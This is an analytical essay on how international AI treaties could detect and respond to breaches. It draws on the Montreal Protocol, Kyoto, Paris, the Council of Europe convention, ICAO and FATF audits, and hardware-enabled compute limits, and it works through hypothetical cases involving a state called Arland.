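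Suppose Arland declares a run of $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, just under the cap. It books its 4,000 H100s for 7.4 days and expects them to work at 38% of peak speed. They reach 41%, so the run uses about $1.04 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is over the cap.

Article IV allows no margin, so by its wording Arland has broken the treaty. Arland has a better argument against the presumption of motive, because American and Chinese inspectors approved the run in writing under the coalition draft. But they approved only a run of the declared size. The technical body can approve small changes to the training procedure in advance, but an overshoot might not count as one.

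The evidence would be unusually good, because the staff would have the code and could have requested copies of the model during training. But if they could measure the total only to within 10%, the true figure might be under the cap. A council that required strong proof could decline to make a finding for that reason alone.

The 1974 nuclear test treaty, which the drafters cite as a precedent for numerical caps, came with an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to this because they could not predict the size of an explosion exactly, although either side could ask for consultations about a breach. An AI treaty could make the same allowance and also require training runs to shut down automatically at the cap, since a training run, unlike an explosion, can be stopped partway. A state that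 repeatedly exceeded the cap by 4% would then have difficulty claiming that it had done so by mistake.

Under the current drafts, the technical staff could let Arland resume the run, but only the council can make a formal finding under Article XI.

### Chips that go missing

In another case, Arland's register lists 4,000 chips and inspectors count 3,952. Arland explains that 48 chips failed and that a contractor scrapped them.

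A state that gives this explanation admits a breach under both drafts. Broken chips count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction, and a state may not destroy chips without supervision. These rules prevent a state from calling chips broken and moving them elsewhere. They also let the council find a violation without deciding whether the contractor was telling the truth.

Deciding whether to find anything more serious is harder. If the chips were H100s working at 40% of peak speed, they would need about 20 months to reach the $10^{24}$ cap, but only six days to reach the $10^{22}$ reporting threshold. Serial numbers, custody records, camera footage and an interview with the contractor might show where the chips went. But states update their registers only every 90 days, so this evidence could be three months old.

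Missing chips do not prove that anyone trained anything, so the presumption about superintelligence would not apply. To find that Arland concealed chips "to evade" its duties, the council would need evidence of purpose, such as an order to move them at night. Without such evidence, the council could more easily defend a finding limited to the unsupervised destruction than an accusation of secret training.

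The duty to keep clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities has no exception for stolen chips. If a gang stole the 48 chips and ran them together elsewhere in Arland, the state could be in breach even if it had guarded them carefully.

### Research that may or may not be banned

The two drafts also define restricted research differently. Suppose an Arland university publishes a method that trains medical-imaging models with 30% less computing, and someone later shows that it works on large language models. Everyone can read the paper, so the dispute would be about how to classify the research.

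The ISIA draft restricts changes to frontier methods that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". This probably covers a 30% saving on language models. The coalition draft permits research on specific applications and restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing needed for general-purpose systems, so Arland could reasonably argue that 30% is not dramatic.

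In both drafts, the agency's Research Controls division interprets these definitions and classifies restricted work as either controlled, which is lawful under monitoring, or prohibited. Every party, including the accused state, has a representative in the division. The division can also propose moving the boundary between the two categories, but neither draft protects research that was lawful when it began. A council could avoid punishing people retroactively by judging work under the definition in force when it was done.

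Intent matters more here than in the other two cases, because researchers cannot always predict what they will discover. Interviews might reveal whether the Arland team knew that its method would work on language models. Agency staff would conduct the interviews under the ISIA draft, and American and Chinese officials would conduct them under the coalition draft. The coalition draft would also let the researcher's home government sit in to guard against misconduct, which could discourage the researcher from contradicting that government.

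Both drafts leave the researcher in a difficult position. Article IX requires her government to punish restricted research severely enough to deter it. The government must also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but the article does not exempt people from punishment when they report their own.

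## When is a breach handled with help rather than blame?

Under the MIRI drafts, a researcher who reports her own accidental discovery may still be punished. Some environmental treaties treat governments more leniently. A state can report its own breach, and other parties may then help pay to end it. This is called a facilitative procedure, and it aims to bring a state back into compliance through advice and assistance rather than penalties. The classic example is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

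### How the Montreal Protocol handles a breach

The parties adopted the procedure in 1992 and clarified it six years later. Under the later text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can begin in three ways:

- Another party can complain in writing to the treaty's secretariat, with supporting information. The secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the accused party normally has three months to reply. The file must reach the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint.
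- The secretariat can question a party if it notices a possible breach while preparing its own reports. If the party does not answer within three months, or diplomacy fails, the secretariat informs the committee.
- A party can report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

The full membership elects the ten parties that make up the Implementation Committee for two years, with a regional balance. The committee normally meets twice a year and seeks an "amicable solution". It identifies the facts and possible causes "as best it can", but it can gather information in a party's territory only if that party invites it.

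Both the accuser and the accused can explain their positions to the committee, but neither can help write or adopt the recommendations, even if it sits on the committee. The MIRI drafts have no such rule for their councils.

The committee only makes recommendations, and the Meeting of the Parties, which brings together all the members, decides what to do. The measures it can take are set out in three lists in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. List A covers assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data. List B covers cautions. List C covers the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as those on trade or funding. The parties can combine measures from different lists, as they did with Russia.

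### Russia misses a deadline

In May 1995, Russia told the other parties that it could not stop producing and using certain ozone-depleting substances by 1 January 1996. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty as an industrialised country, and Russia inherited its obligations just as its economy collapsed. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) explains that the case threatened the whole treaty because Russia was the main supplier of these substances to at least 20 countries in the region, so its conduct also affected whether they complied.

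The Implementation Committee treated a joint statement by Russia and four other countries as a self-report. The Meeting of the Parties acted on it in December 1995, when Russia was still in compliance and the breach was a month away. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the substances to certain former Soviet republics, which could not re-export them. The parties also recommended international aid, to be paid only if Russia settled any questions about its reports with the committee. Werksman describes this package as "the stick and the carrot". Russia objected to it.

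The committee had influence over Russia's funding. Russia was too industrialised to draw on the treaty's own fund, to which it already owed more than $54 million, so it turned to the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. When a country's case was before the committee, the Facility would pay for ozone projects there only with the committee's endorsement.

Most of the facts came from Russia itself. The parties had a partial check because other countries clarified details of their trade with Russia, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31* records. An AI agency could similarly compare chip exporters' records with importers' registers, though this would not show what anyone did with the chips.

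In 1998 the parties to the Montreal Protocol formally noted that Russia had not complied in 1996. It had used 13,955 tonnes of controlled substances that year (weighted by the damage they do to ozone), none of it for exempt purposes. But its use of CFCs had fallen by about 41% in a year. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, Russia would continue to receive aid and be treated like a party in good standing while it kept to its plan. The parties also cautioned Russia that they would consider measures to cut off supplies if it missed its new deadlines, which included ending production of CFCs and halons by June 2000. Russian production ended late in 2000, a few months behind schedule.

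In this case, the parties both recorded the breach and paid to end it, which is close to what Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA's Board to do with South Korea. The case had favourable conditions that an AI treaty might not have. Russia admitted the problem in advance, never rejected the treaty's aims, and needed the money.

The procedure is still in use. A review in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10* found that it worked satisfactorily and asked the committee to recommend ways to protect the treaty when a party repeatedly fails to comply. Much of the committee's work is now modest. In 2025, for example, it told Armenia that the country had not provided enough information to justify revising its past consumption figures, according to the Secretariat's *list of implementation committee recommendations*.

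### Kyoto separates help from penalties

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012, had a Compliance Committee with two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice, arranged assistance and could warn a country that it was likely to miss its limit. The enforcement branch decided whether industrialised countries had met their limits, had kept proper emissions accounts and were eligible to trade allowances. A country over its limit had to write a plan for returning to compliance and lost the right to sell allowances. It also had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne of excess.

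The enforcement branch worked reasonably well on record-keeping. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of flaws in its system for counting emissions, and reinstated it later that year after Greece had dealt with them. The facilitative branch achieved less. In 2006 South Africa complained on behalf of a large group of developing countries that 15 states were late with a report, and the branch could not agree on what to do about most of those 15.

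Canada's case was much more serious. By 2011 its emissions were far above its limit, and that December it announced it would leave the treaty. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended, so the enforcement branch never ruled on Canada's emissions. The 1.3-tonne penalty would have come out of Canada's allowance for a second period, and Canada had no duty to accept a limit for that period.

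Penalties therefore worked on a state that wanted to keep a privilege, but not on one willing to leave. An AI treaty could make a similar privilege, such as access to imported chips, depend on compliance. A state that makes its own chips, or has already stockpiled enough, would have less to lose.

### Paris checks whether the reports arrive

The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped the enforcement branch. Article 15 creates a committee of twelve experts that must be non-adversarial and non-punitive. A state can refer itself to the committee but cannot bring a case against another state. The committee can open a case on its own only for a few procedural failures. The UNFCCC's *PAICC 15 Meeting Report* lists the duties the committee checks: submitting a national climate plan, filing mandatory reports, sending information about climate finance, and taking part in a joint review of progress. If a state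 consents, the committee can also examine serious and persistent inconsistencies in that state's reports. It cannot rule that a plan is too weak or that a state missed its own target.

Even these limited duties have been hard to enforce. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that 45 countries had not submitted a new plan when the committee met in July 2026. Twelve had ignored the committee's repeated questions about the delay, and its next step was to invite them to a meeting.

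The committee has had some success with late reports. The UNFCCC's *PAICC 16 Meeting Report* says that by its sixteenth meeting the committee had resolved 50 of the cases it opened in 2025, and that a senior UN climate lawyer credited its efforts with building momentum. Some of the countries involved would probably have filed eventually anyway. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, counted roughly 59 cases still pending in August 2026.

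A missing report is easy to spot, so the committee does not need inspectors. Under an AI treaty, a similar body could pursue governments that never submitted a chip register, but it would not notice a register that left out a data centre.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of human-rights principles, is gentler still. Countries began signing it in September 2024.

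The Council of Europe's convention (2024) leaves most compliance checking to the parties themselves. Under Article 26, each party must set up or choose an independent body to oversee its own compliance. Under Article 24, each must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the Conference decides. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help parties settle disputes, but the convention gives it no power to find a party in breach.

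According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the Conference's recommendations are not legally binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference has no fixed meeting schedule. It can help with a dispute only as an adviser, and only if the parties involved agree.

These provisions contain only one penalty, and it is unrelated to AI. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for seriously violating the organisation's basic principles.

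The convention also lacks the money that made Montreal's procedure attractive. It encourages parties to help states that have not joined, but according to its explanatory report, this help need not be financial.

The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret training run would therefore usually fall outside the convention, however large it was. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, concludes that the exemptions for national security and the private sector will probably weaken the convention. A committee of the Council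 of Europe's parliamentary assembly was more hopeful, and expected reporting and peer pressure to bring improvements over time (PACE).

None of this has begun, because the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three member-state ratifications are still missing. If the last required ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first reports would be due by April 2029.

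Some of the delay is ordinary, since ratification may need a parliamentary vote or new laws. But Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, suggests that governments may also be wary of the Conference, which could not punish them but could, over time, establish shared expectations about what the convention requires.

### Agreeing on principles first

In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. States that joined would first agree on shared goals and institutions and negotiate more specific rules in later protocols. A protocol on dangerous systems could have its own compliance procedure, perhaps modelled on the Montreal Protocol's.

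The ozone treaties developed this way over seven years. States agreed on a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and adopted the non-compliance procedure in 1992. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall about two-thousandfold in that time. Negotiators of an AI framework would probably need to draft the first protocol and its compliance procedure alongside the convention.

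### Does help suit breaches of an AI treaty?

The best argument for a facilitative procedure is that many governments may want to comply and not know how. Werksman describes a lack of money, technology and administrative capacity as a major cause of non-compliance with the ozone treaty. Both MIRI drafts give a state 120 days to register its chip clusters, including those of private companies. A government with few technical staff could easily miss some. Advisers might help it produce an accurate register, whereas taking away its chips would punish it for poor administration.

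Supporters also expect more states to join a treaty that offers help, but the record is mixed. Nearly every state has joined the Paris Agreement, which has no penalties for breaches. The Council of Europe's convention has none either, and one state ratified it in two years. A gentle procedure probably removes one reason to stay out but doesn't give states a reason to join. As well as a gentle procedure, the Montreal Protocol offered developing countries money, which gave them a reason to join.

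The argument for help rather than blame is much weaker for frontier training. The states most able to train a dangerous model already have the engineers, chips and money to follow the rules. If one of them hides a data centre, it has chosen not to comply, and an offer of training courses will not deter it.

The possible harm is also different. An extra year of Russian CFC production did a little more damage to the ozone layer, which the parties could accept while output was falling. If the fears behind the MIRI drafts are right, one secret training run could produce a system that nobody can control. Even if they are wrong, developers can copy a finished model, so bringing the state back into compliance may not undo the breach.

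Montreal's deadlines would be far too long for such a case. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about $3.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day, so about 325 of them could reach the $10^{24}$ cap in the three months that Montreal gives an accused party to reply. About 160 could reach it in the six months before the complaint has to go to the committee.

Some kinds of help could make the problem worse. The Montreal Protocol's list of assistance includes technology transfer, which for ozone can mean equipment that does not need CFCs. For AI, it could mean chips or expertise in training models. An AI treaty would have to offer narrower help, such as software for chip registers, training for national inspectors, or monitoring equipment.

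### Sending different breaches to different bodies

A treaty could send late or incomplete registers and weak national oversight to a small committee like the Montreal Protocol's. Suspected secret sites, obstruction of inspectors and unauthorised training above the cap would go to the executive council. The MIRI drafts have no such division. Under Article XI, the same council responds to any violation, and the listed measures do not include assistance.

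The two-track design would fix a problem in those drafts, which set no minimum level of seriousness for finding a breach. It would also let the council spend its time on dangerous cases. Deciding which track a case belongs on would be difficult, since a late declaration may be an honest error or the first sign of a hidden training run. The Kyoto Protocol avoided much of this problem by assigning cases according to the duty involved rather than the state's motive.

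For late chip registers, an AI treaty could also use the amount of computing that was possible while the chips were undeclared:

$$\text{possible FLOP} = N \times d \times 3.4 \times 10^{19}$$

Here $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents and $d$ the number of days they went undeclared. If a university is 30 days late in registering 64 chips, the chips could have performed about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 7% of the cap. The case could start with the committee, which would help the university's government correct the register. But the chips could have passed the $10^{22}$ threshold for approval and monitoring, so the staff would need to see the job logs too. If Arland is ten days late in registering 4,000 chips, the chips could have performed about $1.4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and inspectors should visit at once.

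A state could try to defeat this rule by declaring many small clusters late and using them for one run, so the staff would have to add the clusters together. The threshold would also need to change as algorithms improve. Even so, a calculation by the staff would be harder to dispute than a vote on whether a government had acted honestly, and the staff could send a case to the council without accusing anyone of lying.

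A bigger danger is that a cheating state would use the committee to gain time. It could admit to a paperwork problem, request advisers and spend months discussing the register while a hidden run continued. A request for help must therefore not delay an inspection or an order to stop the chips. The Montreal Protocol is a partial precedent, because its procedure leaves formal dispute settlement open and lets the parties issue interim recommendations while a dispute continues. An AI treaty should go further and require automatic transfer of a case if the state misses a short deadline or inspectors find undeclared chips.

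The treaty would also need to give states a reason to report their own breaches. It could promise that a state that files a register late, and reports this before inspectors find out, will not lose chips for the lateness alone. That promise should not cover a prohibited model, which the state would still have to hand over or lock away. Otherwise, a government could finish a secret training run, confess, and keep the model.

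The United States and China might accept the first track more easily than a court. Under the coalition draft, both could keep their veto over the council's most severe measures, while an elected committee would handle late registers by majority vote. As under the Montreal Protocol, the accused state would take no part in the decision. But a late American or Chinese register could conceal far more computing than a small country's, so under the calculation the case would quickly go to the council, where either country could block a finding against itself.

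## What if an agency certifies whole countries and other states restrict trade with those that fail?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates its own AI companies well enough, and certify those that do. Certified countries would restrict imports of AI products from countries that fail, and perhaps exports of AI chips to them. The organization would not make findings that a state cheated, whereas the coalition draft provides for such findings but lets either great power block one against itself.

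### What the agency would check

To earn a certificate, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into its laws and show that its regulator can enforce them. The authors sketch one possible set of standards, under which each country would require licences for:

- models above a threshold such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, whose developers would have to send the regulator their plans before training
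- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 AI chips, whose operators would have to account for the chips they buy and report customers who train frontier models.

Miotti and the coalition draft put their cap at the same $10^{24}$ FLOP, but here a developer could go above it with a licence.

The national regulator would monitor the country's companies. The agency would examine the regulator and judge the country by granting or refusing the certificate. Other states would respond through their own trade laws, banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the agency to monitor its companies, though its government would still impose any penalties.

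In the case of the Arland hall whose power use did not match its log, the International AI Organization would ask whether Arland's regulator had licensed the data centre, whether it ever compared logs with power use, and what it did about the mismatch, rather than whether Arland had trained a prohibited model. Arland might keep its certificate even if a company there had trained an unlicensed model, provided that the regulator caught and punished the company. It could also lose the certificate because of poor regulation, even if no one had trained a model.

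This question is easier to answer than whether Arland cheated. A country that wants a certificate has to show the agency how its regulator works, and a country that refuses doesn't get one, so nobody needs to order a challenge inspection. Foreign officials would also stay out of the most advanced laboratories, which the authors see as an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA.

But a government can regulate its companies well and still run a secret project of its own. An audit would show that the regulator was competent, which is no evidence that the government has no such project.

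The proposal also does not settle what majority the agency's board would need, how a country could appeal, or how the agency would withdraw a certificate. The authors discuss weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus as ways to keep powerful states involved. They also suggest that the board might reserve places for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA's board does for states advanced in nuclear technology. A consensus rule would bring back the veto that certification seemed to avoid.

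### How aviation and banking bodies publish a failure

Trager and colleagues draw on three existing bodies. One is the International Maritime Organization, whose audits can lead ports to detain or turn away a country's ships. The other two are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

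ICAO began auditing states in 1999 and moved to continuous monitoring in January 2013, according to ICAO. Its auditors examine how well a government oversees aviation safety. By January 2025 they had worked in 187 states, or 97% of the membership (ICAO 2025). ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance and separately lists states with a "Significant Safety Concern". ICAO uses this term when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate safety risk.

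An audit in January 2015 reportedly found that Thailand met only 21 of the 100 criteria checked, with problems in areas such as personnel licensing and training. ICAO issued a significant safety concern after Thailand's aviation department failed to deal adequately with the shortcomings, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*.

ICAO cannot ground anyone's aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Trager and colleagues would let states run similar checks on AI regulators, but warn that this could make the agency's certificate less valuable.

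FATF's process is more elaborate. Experts from other countries evaluate a country's laws and whether they work in practice. They visit the country, draft a report and meet the country's officials. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting. Under the procedures that FATF (2022) published for its next round of evaluations, the country has the burden of proving that it complies. The MIRI drafts leave open who has that burden.

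A bad report can lead to a public listing, as FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains:

1. The country enters a review if its ratings are poor enough. One trigger is 20 or more failing or partly failing grades on FATF's 40 recommendations. Another is a low score on at least six of the eleven measures of how well its system works.
2. It has a year to fix the problems before FATF can name it publicly.
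3. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the country and requires a high-level political commitment to carry it out.
4. FATF publishes its lists after plenary meetings in February, June and October. The "grey list" names countries that have committed to fixing their problems by agreed deadlines, and the "black list" names high-risk countries.

At its plenary of 23 to 25 October 2024, FATF added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon to the grey list, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23 25 October 2024* (2024). Any of the four that entered review because of a poor evaluation must already have had its year of grace, which would have started by October 2023. FATF removed Senegal at the same meeting after a successful visit there.

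An AI agency could usefully copy FATF's numerical triggers. The IAEA's Board would have found it harder to let South Korea off if a set number of failures had automatically opened a review. The people who award the ratings would still have discretion, but only over one narrow question at a time. FATF can also open a review of a country that does not allow timely publication of its evaluation, so a government cannot escape review by suppressing a bad report.

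The grey list is worth copying too. Trager and colleagues describe a certificate that a country gets only for full compliance, but a trade ban would be harsh if the country's regulator were merely short of staff. A probationary list would give the country time to hire people. Aviation also offers a precedent for helping such countries. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO and experts from four countries trained staff there. Members of the Montreal Protocol similarly pay for each other's compliance.

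As evidence that such schemes work, the authors point out that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase shows that governments responded to pressure, but not that criminals laundered less money, which the authors concede is hard to assess. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers grew enormously, but better aircraft probably explain much of that drop.

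### Would trading partners exclude a large state?

If the agency refused the United States a certificate, other countries would have to stop importing goods with American AI anywhere in the supply chain. That could hurt them as much as it hurt the United States. They could also withhold chips, but this might put little pressure on the United States because NVIDIA is an American company.

To get states to enforce the trade restrictions, Trager and colleagues mainly propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified partner would then risk losing its own certificate. Governments normally have to find the political will to punish a violator, but under this rule refusing to punish would be the harder choice. The rule would work well against a medium-sized country, because each partner would lose little by enforcing it and a lot by refusing.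 It might not survive a dispute with the United States or China. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few key markets left, the scheme could shrink to a voluntary version or collapse.

They also suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and let others join later. A group of allies would agree on standards faster and share more information, but states outside it would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate.

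Trager and colleagues last revised their proposal in September 2023. Later work on AI treaties, including *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), still cites it. The bigger change since then has been at FATF, which has tried to put more pressure on wealthy countries. Under criteria it announced on 17 October 2024 (FATF, 2024), FATF gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, and mostly spares the least developed countries. FATF's president told AML Intelligence that a member that met the criteria would "automatically enter the process".

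Tom Keatinge, of the British think tank RUSI, said in its *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that he wanted FATF to go further and hold international financial centres to higher standards. None of the four countries added to the grey list a week later was a leading financial centre. Entering a review also does not by itself put a country on the public list, and FATF's members still adopt the report on which the review depends.

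Evidence from aviation is more encouraging, since the United States lets ICAO audit its regulator, the FAA. One audit found no Significant Safety Concern there, according to The Air Current. Because the FAA passed, the audit did not test whether other countries would have turned away American airlines if it had failed.

Customs officers would also have difficulty telling which goods to stop. Officials can see an aircraft from a blacklisted country when it lands, but they cannot tell by looking at a car which model wrote its software, or where a company trained that model. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and mention techniques for marking digital files and recording who has handled them. A seller trying to evade the ban could leave the marks off or sell through a company in a certified country. Restrictions on chip exports would be easier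 to enforce.

### Could a country challenge the trade ban?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit discrimination between trading partners, so an uncertified country might claim that the restrictions were illegal. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably be lawful, assuming that trade law covers AI at all, which is debatable. WTO agreements allow restrictions that protect life and health, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. They also allow a state to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers relies heavily on international standards, so the new agency could strengthen the legal case by setting standards for AI.

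The restrictions might still have to pass a necessity test. A WTO panel would consider how important their aim was, how much they contributed to it, and how severely they limited trade. It would also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

A scheme that certifies countries could hurt careful companies. Suppose one in Arland loses its foreign customers because Arland's regulator is weak. Arland could argue that the agency should inspect the company directly, as it already offers to do for small states. Supporters of the scheme could reply that inspections achieve little unless the home government punishes violations, and an uncertified country has failed to show it can do that. This reply seems strong for a company training frontier models, but weaker for one that sells a translation app.

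### Are the audits fast enough?

ICAO carried out its thousandth audit activity in 2023, 24 years after its audits started, an average of one per member every four or five years. FATF aims to evaluate each country every 5 to 11 years. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needed $10^{24}$ FLOP to train at the time of one audit would need only about $4 \times 10^{21}$ five years later, far below the licensing threshold unless someone had lowered it.

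Trager and colleagues expect the agency to revise its standards often and national regulators to adopt the changes quickly. They think a private or public-private body could revise standards faster than a traditional intergovernmental one. But setting a good threshold requires knowing how efficient the best training methods have become, and the states with that knowledge may not want to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest such a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, though they expect other governments to find the recommendation less persuasive.

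Slow audits matter less here than slow inspections would under the MIRI drafts, because the national regulator is supposed to watch companies all the time. But a regulator could pass its audit and then stop doing its job. FATF's year of grace would then be far too long, because in a year Arland's 4,000 H100s, working at 40% of their peak speed, could perform about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, enough for 50 training runs at the licensing threshold. An AI agency would need the power to suspend certificates immediately, which the proposal does not describe.

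### Military AI stays outside

The scheme covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. If Arland's ministry of defence took over the hall of 4,000 chips, the agency would have no reason to ask how the chips were being used. It is also unclear whether the scheme would cover a private company that trained a model under a defence contract.

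One reason the authors give for excluding military AI is that companies were doing most of the frontier work. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also argue that arms control is slow, and that waiting for it would leave civilian risks unregulated. They want governments to pursue military agreements in parallel and use the civilian scheme to test monitoring methods.

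These are good reasons to start with companies, but certification could widen the gap. If civilian projects need licences and military ones don't, a government that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to move its most dangerous work into the military.

An auditor would struggle to see how large the gap was. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. Governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished rules, so an outsider cannot tell whether any rules exist. The agency could certify that a country supervised its companies properly without knowing how, or whether, anyone supervised its army's AI.

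## Can chips detect a breach and respond to it without a vote?

An auditor who cannot enter a military data centre might still learn something from the chips inside, if chipmakers had built in a way to report what the chips do. Some researchers would go further and have chips stop prohibited work automatically. This would remove the need to vote on each case, but people would still have to agree on the rules, sign the software that applies them and deal with its mistakes.

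### What the chips would do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI chips or servers that reports on or limits how people use them. Such a function could take over different parts of the work that drafts now give to inspectors and councils:

- **Reporting.** The chip keeps a signed record of its work, such as how much computing went into a training run. This helps with fact-finding, but people still judge and respond.
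- **Licensing.** The chip works only while it has a valid operating licence, which some authority must keep renewing. That authority can respond to a suspected breach by letting the licence lapse.
- **Rule enforcement.** The chip checks each job against a set of rules and does not run a job that breaks them. People made the judgment earlier, when they wrote the rules.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device that could detect a breach and respond to it. A tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which can read everything that enters or leaves the chip. The processor can encrypt and sign its reports, so a foreign government could learn that a run stayed under a cap without seeing the model. Owners might have to install an update every three months or so, and the processor would block the chip if they didn't.

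The rules can only cover what the device can measure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the system's owner wants to fix the weaknesses or an attacker wants to exploit them.

A cap on training compute is easier to program because it is a number, but no chip could apply it alone. If 4,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed shared a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, each would work for about a week, which is not unusual for a chip. The chips would have to combine their records or have data on the size of their cluster.

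### Should the hardware enforce the rules or only check them?

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, states install the devices on a large share of their data-centre chips and use them to prove that they are following the rules. The hardware does not block anything. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing proof, the other states retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules themselves.

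In a ruleset-based agreement, most or all of the devices would enforce the same rules. The rules might block the training of any model above a compute threshold unless it passed certain safety checks. No state could change the rules alone. A government that wanted to leave would have to build up a supply of unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react.

Under a verification-based agreement, the inspectors who found that Arland's power meter and log did not match could have asked for the chips' signed record of those three weeks. If Arland had refused to release it, other states would have had to decide what the refusal meant. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a prohibited run would have stopped at the cap, so the council would not have needed to vote. A weather model could have kept running if the rules had correctly classified it as something other than AI training.

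Automatic enforcement sounds stronger, but Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. They model two great powers deciding whether to stay in. If staying is worth 1 to each of them, neither gains by leaving first when

$$V \times (1 - c) \times w < 1$$

where $V$ is the value of winning an AI race, $c$ the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and $w$ the chance that the first to leave wins. With $V = 1.5$ and $c = 10\%$, the agreement holds as long as $w$ is below 74%. When the hardware only verifies, a state that detects cheating can respond at once, so $w$ should stay fairly close to 50%. But if one state escaped an enforced rule set, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and $w$ could be much higher.

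The paper acknowledges that these results are sensitive to how much a state values winning. At $V = 2$, the limit falls to 56%. The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. If a state thought that losing would be half as good as staying in the agreement, the limit in the original example would fall from 74% to 61%. The model is therefore weak evidence that either agreement would last. The comparison between them is more convincing, because it depends mainly on how quickly the other side can respond.

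Enforcement would be safer than retaliation if a few hours of prohibited work could cause a catastrophe or give one state a decisive advantage, because retaliation would then come too late. The April 2025 paper did not consider this scenario particularly plausible.

### Who holds the keys?

Under a ruleset-based agreement, states vote on the rules, not on whether a particular state has broken them. Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic design in which a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign a rule change before any device accepts it. Smaller states could share an approver. Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard to write a rule aimed at one country, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI block precautions that all the others want.

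Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. But if the United States and China could not agree on the next update, chips would lock down worldwide, including in countries that had done nothing wrong. Under the proposal, some fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority, could prevent this by extending the current rules. With only three approvers, however, two could threaten to withhold the extension to extract something from the third.

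States could use weighted votes instead. If a new rule needed 10 votes out of 15, a state would need six votes to block it on its own. The great powers would probably insist on having that many, which would bring back the veto.

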